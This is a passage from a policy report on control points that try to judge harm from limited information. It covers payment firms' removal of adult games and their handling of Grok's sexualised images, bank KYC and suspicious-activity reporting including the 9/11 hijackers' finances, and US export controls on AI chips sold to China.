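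The argument is strongest for a processor that is one of many and weaker for Visa and Mastercard, because an online shop that both refuse loses the payment method most of its customers use. *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games*, a petition by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, treats the removals as censorship and says they significantly affected LGBTQ+ content and independent developers. In a statement quoted by GamesRadar, the IGDA complained that the companies had communicated little and had disproportionately harmed developers of legal and consensual work. Robert Yang learned from social media that itch.io had hidden his game *Radiator 2*. A developer known as Boarlord told 404 Media that many trans and queer people had lived on itch.io sales or used them to supplement their income, and that lasting restrictions would end many of those livelihoods.

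The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) had already raised similar objections in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about how Mastercard treated adult content. The complaint cited surveys in which more than half of sex workers reported a bad experience with a financial institution. In one survey, one in six reported having a card closed or an application refused.

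The campaigners and the developers who objected are partly arguing about different games. Few people defended *No Mercy*, and *Radiator 2* did not fit the description in the letter. Removing only games that invite the player to enjoy committing rape would have met most of the campaigners' stated aims and spared most of the developers who objected. But someone would have had to play the games and take responsibility for the decisions, and the payment firms were not offering to do that.

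### What came back and what changed

itch.io began restoring free adult games on 31 July, eight days after hiding them. No card payment is involved in a free download, so these were the easiest to bring back. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said that paid games would return slowly while talks with the processors continued. The company suspended Stripe payments for adult content, looked for other processors and planned stricter age checks. It also planned to make creators confirm that their work complied with the rules of the processors linked to their accounts. That is a certification, and a hard one to give honestly, since itch.io admitted that many items on its new list of prohibited themes "can be argued either way". Some pages it removed for good. Valve, for its part, offered developers of retired games a credit towards distributing a different one.

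Age checks have added another proxy, credit card ownership. By September 2026, Steam was asking Australians to link a credit card to prove they were adults (Plunkett, 2026, *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*), although millions of Australians do not have one.

Political pressure on US payment firms has meanwhile shifted towards keeping accounts open. On 7 August 2025, six days after Mastercard's statement, President Trump signed an order against "debanking", the practice of denying people financial services because of their views or their lawful business. In March 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about debanking. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the letters cite publicly reported cases at PayPal and Stripe. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the letters a significant step because they extend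 the policy to payment companies that are not banks (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*).

The letter to Visa directly addresses the kind of delegation seen in the Steam case. The FTC (2026) warned the company against refusing customers for their political or religious views and against tolerating such refusals by its member banks. A network that accepts the FTC's position cannot defend itself by saying that a bank or processor made the decision. Ferguson also mentioned people who lose services because they have angered "overzealous activists", and many developers would describe their own experience in roughly the same way.

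Yet the letter may do little for adult games. The order covers "lawful business activities", which is broad enough to include selling them, but Ferguson's warning is mainly about politics and religion. He also objects to refusals that are inconsistent with a company's own terms or otherwise unfair. Rule 5.12.7 gives Mastercard sole discretion, so a refusal under it is consistent with Mastercard's terms, and a game developer would have to show that the refusal was otherwise unfair.

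Regulators kept up the pressure that autumn, again mainly over politics. In October, a federal bank regulator said that some of the largest American banks had let political concerns affect whom they served, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that the bureau may run into the limits of its authority.

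Mastercard has also told acquiring banks to check merchants more closely. Under new rules on scams, which took full effect in July 2026, banks must scan a new merchant's website before processing its payments and investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*. The scan gives the bank more information than a category code and an amount. It could help the bank catch a fake shop, but the bank would not learn from it what a game's content means.

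A 2026 dispute over vapes shows how much the penalties matter. In May, Mastercard reminded acquiring banks that merchants selling unauthorised vapes were breaking its standards. After fuel retailers and others objected, Mastercard's general counsel replied that the company had not asked any bank to drop sellers of lawful products (Hall, 2026). The letter used almost the same words about lawful purchases as the statement on games, but this time Mastercard also paused the penalties to give banks more time to comply. Such a rule suits vapes better than games, because a bank can check whether the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised a product.

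### Payment firms and Grok's images

Rule 5.12.7 seems to fit some images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, better than it fits most games. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 Grok images made over 11 days, and estimated that Grok had made 23,000 such images in that period.

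The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* accuses payment firms of a double standard. It notes that they had aggressively policed child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for years. They had also pressured Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, some of which people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts the harm from those images with the Steam games, which had few defenders but were fiction.

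Payment firms at first had one reasonable excuse for not acting against Grok, because free users could make images without any card payment. That excuse weakened around 9 January, when Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the change insulting and ineffective. Subscribers now paid for the tool, but their payments still did not show what they made with it. A bank could have refused payments for all X subscriptions, much as the processors had threatened Steam's whole shop. X's size and its owner's political influence may have made that less attractive, though this is a guess.

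xAI acted after widespread public criticism. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as everyone else, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI could apply such a block to the pictures themselves, which a bank handling the subscriptions never sees.

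## Bank reports of suspicious transactions

The know-your-customer (KYC) check comes from banking. In the United States it grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to help the government find money laundering, or passing criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses so that the money looks lawful. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter by the 9/11 Commission's staff, gives two reasons for this arrangement. Banks seemed better placed than the government to notice laundering, and it seemed less intrusive for a bank to watch its own customers than for the government to watch everyone's accounts.

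A bank can report unusual activity only if it knows what is usual for each customer. It therefore has to find out who really owns an account, roughly where the money comes from and what transactions to expect. After the September 11 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to do more to verify their customers' identities, and the Treasury issued detailed rules in May 2003.

### What makes a bank file a report

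A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, however innocent the reason. It files a suspicious activity report only when it judges that a transaction looks suspicious. The usual minimum for these reports is $5,000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Bank tellers learn to spot warning signs, and software looks for transactions that are out of character for the customer. A large cash deposit, for example, is normal for Walmart but odd for someone whose only declared income is a Social Security cheque. An analyst looks into each alert. If the suspicion remains, the bank has 30 days to send a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that keeps the reports, and another 30 if it can't identify a suspect. The bank must not tell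 the customer about the report. It may still process the payment, which experts quoted by BuzzFeed News in 2020 called a loophole, because the bank can profit from the transactions it flags.

The system works fairly well against money laundering, because drug dealers have a lot of cash to move and often no business that would explain it. Many split the cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, but a run of $9,000 deposits is itself a reason to file a suspicious activity report. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023.

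But a bank can't see what a payment is for. Suppose an Islamic charity collects small donations and wires a large sum to Chechnya every month. The money may feed civilians in a war zone, pay fighters, or do both, and the bank sees the same transfer in each case. If anyone diverts the money, they will probably do so overseas, after it has reached another office of the same charity.

### The money behind the September 11 attacks

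Roth, Greenburg and Wille, in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, the staff study to which that chapter belongs, put the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' accounts in the United States over nearly two years. (The Commissioners saw drafts but did not approve the text.)

The 9/11 Commission's appendix *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* traces the money almost transfer by transfer. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai, sent $119,500 in six transfers between April and September 2000. The smallest were $5,000. The largest, $70,000, went to an account that Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi held jointly at SunTrust Bank in Florida. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the attacks, was displeased when he heard about this transfer because he thought such a large sum would alert the security services. Ali was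 not worried, since he knew that computer companies in Dubai often moved that much.

An accomplice in Germany wired another $10,000 or so. The hijackers also carried in cash and traveller's cheques, and some drew on foreign accounts with bank cards. They opened their American accounts in their own names, with their own passports, and made occasional large deposits followed by many small withdrawals. This pattern was ordinary for foreign students, and some of them said they were students. A KYC check would have confirmed their names and found nothing wrong.

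The closest any bank came to suspicion was in June 2001, when a SunTrust branch refused to cash a cheque for $2,180. Shehhi had shown identity documents with different addresses, and his signature didn't seem to match the one on file. The manager sent other branches a routine alert to watch the account for fraud. Two hijackers also opened an account in San Diego with $9,900, just under the level at which banks must report cash deposits. That may look suspicious in hindsight, but one such deposit is weak evidence of any wrongdoing, let alone of a plan to hijack aircraft.

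No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and the 9/11 Commission staff concluded that, even in hindsight, no bank should have. The finding is strong because the staff had the complete bank records and good reason to look for failures. A US intelligence assessment from August 2002, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Facilitating Disaster*, had similarly found that the transactions could not have alerted anyone without some other cause for suspicion.

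Banks and investigators then tried to work out what a terrorist's account looks like. The FBI noticed that the hijackers had come to banks in groups, called themselves students, spent heavily on flight schools and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. These traits described the last plot, and the next group could easily avoid them. A consortium of large New York banks worked with government investigators for two years on a better profile and concluded that it could not be done. The 9/11 Commission staff feared that banks without a useful profile would fall back on religion or nationality, which would be unfair to many customers and still not find terrorists.

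### An alarm and a record

A control point can serve as an alarm, by detecting a problem before anyone else does, or as a record that investigators search once they suspect someone. The hijackers' banks had no chance of raising the alarm, but their records could have been extremely useful.

By August 2001 the government had reason to believe that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al Qaeda operatives in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. They paid for hotel rooms by debit card, which could have led the FBI to them. On 27 August Hazmi used his card to buy tickets for himself and his brother on American Airlines Flight 77. Shared addresses and accounts opened at the same time could have connected all five hijackers on that flight.

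In terms of the model at the start of the report, the features visible to the bank, *x*, were the same in both uses, but in one of them somebody outside the bank supplied a name. A foreign student who receives a large wire transfer is almost certainly harmless. If intelligence agencies also link that student to al Qaeda, the probability of a threat is much higher, and the base-rate problem mostly disappears.

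The FBI would still have had to guess which of several thousand banks to ask. Since the attacks, section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act has let investigators ask all of them about a person at once, through FinCEN. In one terrorism case, agents had found two accounts by ordinary methods, and this procedure turned up 19 more. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 requests that year, covering 6,883 subjects and producing 64,259 positive responses. The banks report only whether they have a match, and investigators need a subpoena or similar order to see the transactions.

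The identity check matters most here, although it would not have flagged the hijackers. A search for Khalid al Mihdhar finds nothing if he banks under another name. A search can also return too many people. An official at one large institution told the Commission staff that New York City alone had 85 men called Mohamed Atta. A bank that has recorded dates of birth and passport numbers can tell them apart.

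Victims can also identify fraudulent payments that looked ordinary enough to go through. When someone realises that a fraudster has tricked them into wiring money abroad, FinCEN can quickly pass the details to its foreign counterparts. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in such transfers to this programme in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of the money.

### What happens to 4.8 million reports

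Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports.

Nobody knows how many of these reports lead to an arrest or even a telephone call. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't pass that information on to the banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive government-wide data on the outcomes of financial crime investigations. The Justice Department set out to build a database for this data through its drug task force organisation, but the organisation shut down in 2025 and GAO's recommendation remains open.

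The best available figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who do track where their cases start. FinCEN's review gives these for fiscal 2025, counting all types of Bank Secrecy Act report together:

| IRS criminal investigations | Share |
|---|---|
| Began with a report (alarm) | 11.7% |
| Investigators searched the reports (record) | 94% |
| New cases whose main subject appeared in at least one report | 88.6% |

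Suspicious activity reports started about nine-tenths of the cases in the first row, or roughly 10% of all new investigations. By the IRS's count, the data were the first signal in fewer than one in eight cases, although its head of criminal investigation, Guy Ficco, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" when the agency announced the figures (IRS, 2026).

These are shares of investigations, and the share of reports that start an investigation must be far smaller. In the five programmes that FinCEN lists, FBI subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's filings. The share for all agencies together is higher, since others will have been interested in other reports, but a report that names a suspect did not necessarily help to catch that person.

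Critics find this a poor return. Sources told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that most suspicious activity reports are never read. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, uses the IRS figures to argue that the reports have become less valuable four years in a row, and points out that most of them concern people who simply used a lot of cash. According to GAO, police and other investigators had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4% of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023.

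An unopened report may still be needed one day, since no bank can know in advance whose name an investigator will look up. A record can be worth keeping even if investigators consult only a few entries in a hundred, unlike an alarm, which people soon ignore if it is wrong 99 times in 100. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies with access called currency transaction reports important to their work, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation. Some reports are also useful in bulk. In September 2026, FinCEN used 33,904 of them to trace about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

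However, several of the figures used to support the system are weaker evidence than they seem. FinCEN reports 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, but 61.4 million of these came through agencies' own computer systems, and a search may find nothing. Counts of opened reports also say little about use, because the IRS investigators' system logs a report as accessed whenever a page containing it loads. Most people under investigation for financial crimes appear in the database, but this is unsurprising when it gains more than 20 million cash reports a year. In FinCEN's latest user survey, about nine in ten respondents found the data valuable, but FinCEN itself warns that response rates were low. GAO found response rates of only 2 to 10% for the 2018–2022 surveys.

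In GAO's survey, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of the cash reports, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that the government could give up many of the cash reports and lose little. The case for keeping suspicious activity reports is stronger, because they serve as a record and one in ten IRS investigations starts from them.

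### Accounts closed out of caution

A bank may pay far more for missing a launderer than for the analyst's time spent reporting a harmless customer. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty for a broker-dealer under the Act. Some of the fined firms had behaved very badly, but the fines give every other bank a reason to file a report when in doubt.

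They also give the bank a reason to close the account, because one customer is worth little to it, just as one game was worth little to Steam. The customer may then be unable to receive wages or pay rent. The risk is greatest for customers whose lawful activity looks suspicious, such as a charity that works in war zones or a shop that takes mostly cash. The sex workers in the surveys cited by the American Civil Liberties Union had faced similar caution.

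FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and convictions but not closed accounts, so it shows the system's benefits but not the harm to customers who lose their accounts. Those customers often can't tell why it happened. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, so the safest course for their staff has been to say nothing.

On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to loosen the limits on what banks tell customers. *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks may discuss the facts behind a report as long as they don't disclose the report itself. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that a closure could relate to suspected fraud, or ask what a transaction was for and where the money came from. The answers could supply information that the payment lacks, though a careful launderer can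 produce an invoice as easily as an honest shopkeeper can. The statement restates existing law and doesn't oblige banks to explain their decisions.

### Fewer reports, or better ones

FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform in April that would let institutions move resources from routine compliance to higher-risk customers and activities. Regulators would focus on significant or systemic failures and worry less about technical ones. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, as JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes. If examiners act on that, banks will have less reason to file reports and close accounts defensively, but they may also have less reason to look for suspicious transactions. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US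 regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

The proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. House Republicans asked for higher thresholds in June, as Orrick (2026) reports, and the Treasury is considering them. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO estimates that this adjustment would have cut the annual number of cash reports by at least 90%. An earlier FinCEN analysis found that doubling the thresholds for cash and suspicious activity reports would have removed 65% of cash reports in 2018 but only 21% of suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that losing either type of report would harm their investigations.

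Meanwhile, FinCEN has tightened reporting requirements in places where it expects more crime. Until March 2027, money transfer firms and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also suggested considering how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The length of the relationship is a sensible proxy for many purposes, because a bank with ten years of a customer's transactions can better judge what is unusual. It would have put the September 11 hijackers in the less trusted group, but it would have done the same to every other foreign student who had recently opened an account.

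Other changes affect the records that investigators can search. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, leaving the duty only on some foreign companies. Three months later FinCEN proposed that financial institutions collect information to verify the owners of their business customers, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026). Many separate banks would hold this information, and only for companies that have opened accounts with them.

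## Export controls on AI chips

A company that exports AI chips learns most of what it will ever know about them at the sale, whereas a bank sees a customer's payments for as long as the account stays open. AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and the American company Nvidia is the leading maker. Nvidia needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send its advanced chips to China.

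The exporter and the licensing officer know the chip model, the quantity, the destination, the buyer and the stated use, but not what the chips will compute. Training a chatbot to answer shoppers and training a program to find tanks in satellite photographs both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The same chips can do both jobs, so the two orders could look identical.

### How the rules measure a chip

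American rules start with the item. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but quicker to process. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

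For example, Nvidia advertises that its H200 chip performs 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips half of the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. TPP doesn't count this gain, so the relevant figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Using 16-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Including the sparsity gain would give 31,664, which would wrongly put the H200 over the current China rule's limit of 21,000.

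### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had both processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It also made the H800, a version of its more powerful H100 with data exchange slowed in the same way.

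A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished AI model. The MI308, made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, was also below the limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, though it relented that summer.

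These redesigns were legal, like the French houses built with few windows to reduce the window tax. Each rule measured only some of the properties that made a chip useful, and the designers preserved as much as they could of the others. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, describes the government as tightening the controls year after year to close loopholes.

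BIS's January 2026 rule is meant to prevent another round. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit. It limits memory speed as well as TPP. The table compares four chips using their makers' published figures.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Under both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
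| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |
| *2026 limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |

The MI325X falls within the limits by less than half a percent. BIS names it and the H200 as examples in the rule, so officials appear to have set the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow.

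### The case for counting chips

Controlling chips makes most sense if the feared harm is a country's overall ability to train and run powerful models. Suppose that training a large model takes 10²⁶ operations and that each H200 manages 40% of its 16-bit peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A developer would need eight years with 1,000 chips, but only a little over three months with 30,000. Officials can therefore limit what anyone can train by limiting the number of chips, without inspecting any code.

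Quantity is a better proxy for harm with chips than it was with fertilizer, where six tonnes on a field did no harm, because every extra chip adds to the ability that the government is worried about. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. His *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that a million H200s would raise the computing power that China installs for AI in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. That implies Chinese factories could supply the equivalent of only about 400,000 H200s in the year. If that is right, China cannot easily replace the American chips it is refused, and the argument for limiting quantity depends on that. McGuire also made this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment: Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia*.

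The main objection is that most of these chips are used for civilian work. ITIF agrees that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting them off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Steinfeld (2025) argues in *Chips, China, and Choke Points* that many of the controls undermine their own security goals and risk devastating the American chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether controls on hardware alone can stop China from developing advanced AI, though a delay might still be worthwhile.

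ITIF's position depends on telling military orders from civilian ones, which is easy when the buyer is an army but very hard when it is a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. McGuire avoids this difficulty by proposing to refuse all AI chips to China. By his reasoning, refusing a civilian buyer isn't a false alarm, because he also wants to prevent China's AI industry from growing stronger. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as harm than about what an official can see.

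Counting chips also works better against some harms than others. An army running a finished model for one task may need only a few hundred chips, which would hardly show up in a shipment of a million. No plausible limit on volume would prevent that, so somebody has to know who is using the chips.

### What the January 2026 rule asks for

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Before then, officials were supposed to refuse such applications unless they had a good reason to approve them. Now they consider each application on its merits if the chip is below the policy's limits and the exporter makes a long list of certifications.

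To qualify in 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 *and* a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. McGuire's summary uses "or" instead of "and", which would make the rule much looser because a chip with slow memory could then have any amount of computing power. In 2022, by contrast, requiring both conditions made the rule looser. The ban applied only to chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one of them.

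The exporter must also keep the computing power it sends to China and Macau in each chip model to no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. McGuire cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. The cap protects America's lead over China, but it rises with American sales and isn't tied to any amount of computing power that would be dangerous. McGuire calculates that China could buy 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips in 2027 if the government applied the formula to them.

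Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | What the exporter provides | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is below the limits | Tests of a sample from every shipment | Well: an independent American laboratory measures the chips |
| Volume cap | Shipment figures | Fairly well, from sales records |
| No delay to American customers | Certification with supporting data | Poorly: it depends on what factories would otherwise have made |
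| No military, intelligence or weapons use | Certification | Poorly once the chips are in China |
| Buyer keeps out forbidden remote users | Buyer's KYC procedures and a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places | Partly: officials can check the names but not who later logs in |

Conditions on the item and quantity are near the top of the table, and conditions on purpose are near the bottom. To judge purpose, BIS relies on information from the exporter, the exporter relies on the buyer, and a buyer that rents out computing power relies on its own customers. A false answer anywhere along that chain can reach BIS in a certification that an American company made in good faith.

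### Proving that a certification is false

McGuire objects that the government could hardly enforce these promises. To punish an exporter for a false certification, the Commerce Department would have to prove both that it was false and that the exporter knew this. He thinks that would be difficult, if not impossible. He also points out that the most likely buyers, such as the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, have documented relationships with China's military and security services.

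Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. The rule doesn't specify the methods or the relevant elements. Sales figures are fairly easy to audit, but American officials can't enter a data centre in China without the Chinese government's consent, and a visit wouldn't reveal what the machines had been computing the week before.

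Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also defended the rule, reminding colleagues that it forbids approval if there is a military end user. His fellow Republican Bill Huizenga welcomed the rule but said it would be only as good as the government's willingness to enforce it. At a congressional hearing in February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he deferred to Trump and said that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms. At that point, according to Reuters, Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed KYC condition.

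Nvidia argues instead that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended that argument before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the company's licence applications had described the military risk accurately (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The argument is plausible for a weapon that needs spare parts for twenty years, but much less convincing for research or for training a model, because the army would still have the model if Washington cut off chip sales.

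### What buyers have received

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power in November 2026 to publish the AI chip licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 approved chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

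This supports McGuire's doubts about the buyers, but it doesn't prove that anyone certified falsely. A company on the Pentagon's list can still use its chips to run a shopping site, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. This is more worrying for the licensing system. Those agencies may know things about a buyer that the application leaves out, so overruling them can discard the little information the government has about end use.

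Approval also does not mean delivery. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or a fifth of what McGuire's figures imply China could make in a year.

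Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, then said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but Beijing had been restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's sales to China. On these figures, Beijing has kept out far more chips than the American volume cap has.

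### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Smuggled chips escape the volume cap and the certifications. Nobody has published a reliable count of them, but court cases give some idea of the amounts. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Lutnick on H200 Sales* cites a Justice Department press release from 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, which said the department had shut down a "major China-linked" smuggling network. Prosecutors valued the chips in that case at $160 million or more. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes a later case in which prosecutors charged three people over an order for about 750 servers containing nearly $170 million of restricted chips. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be about 6,000 chips.

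Both cases involved few chips compared with the hundreds of thousands that BIS has approved. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power, may have been a much bigger leak. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history, drawing on the New York Times. In late 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

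Breivik's fertilizer order looked like any other farmer's, but Megaspeed's chip purchases looked far too large for the company. That didn't prove wrongdoing, since young cloud companies often borrow heavily once they have a big customer, but it was a good reason to find out who was really behind Megaspeed. Nvidia could see the warning signs, but it was earning money from the sales, so it had little private incentive to investigate.

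Huang told the senators that he did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman, Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment there. Senators also asked about his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said that he had not believed she was a Chinese agent and that he had never given her confidential information.

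Even after June 2025, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire suggests that one source may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist, since the rules don't forbid sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. An exporter can refuse to supply a customer and still have little control over what its other customers resell. Huang told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire considers the most important question.

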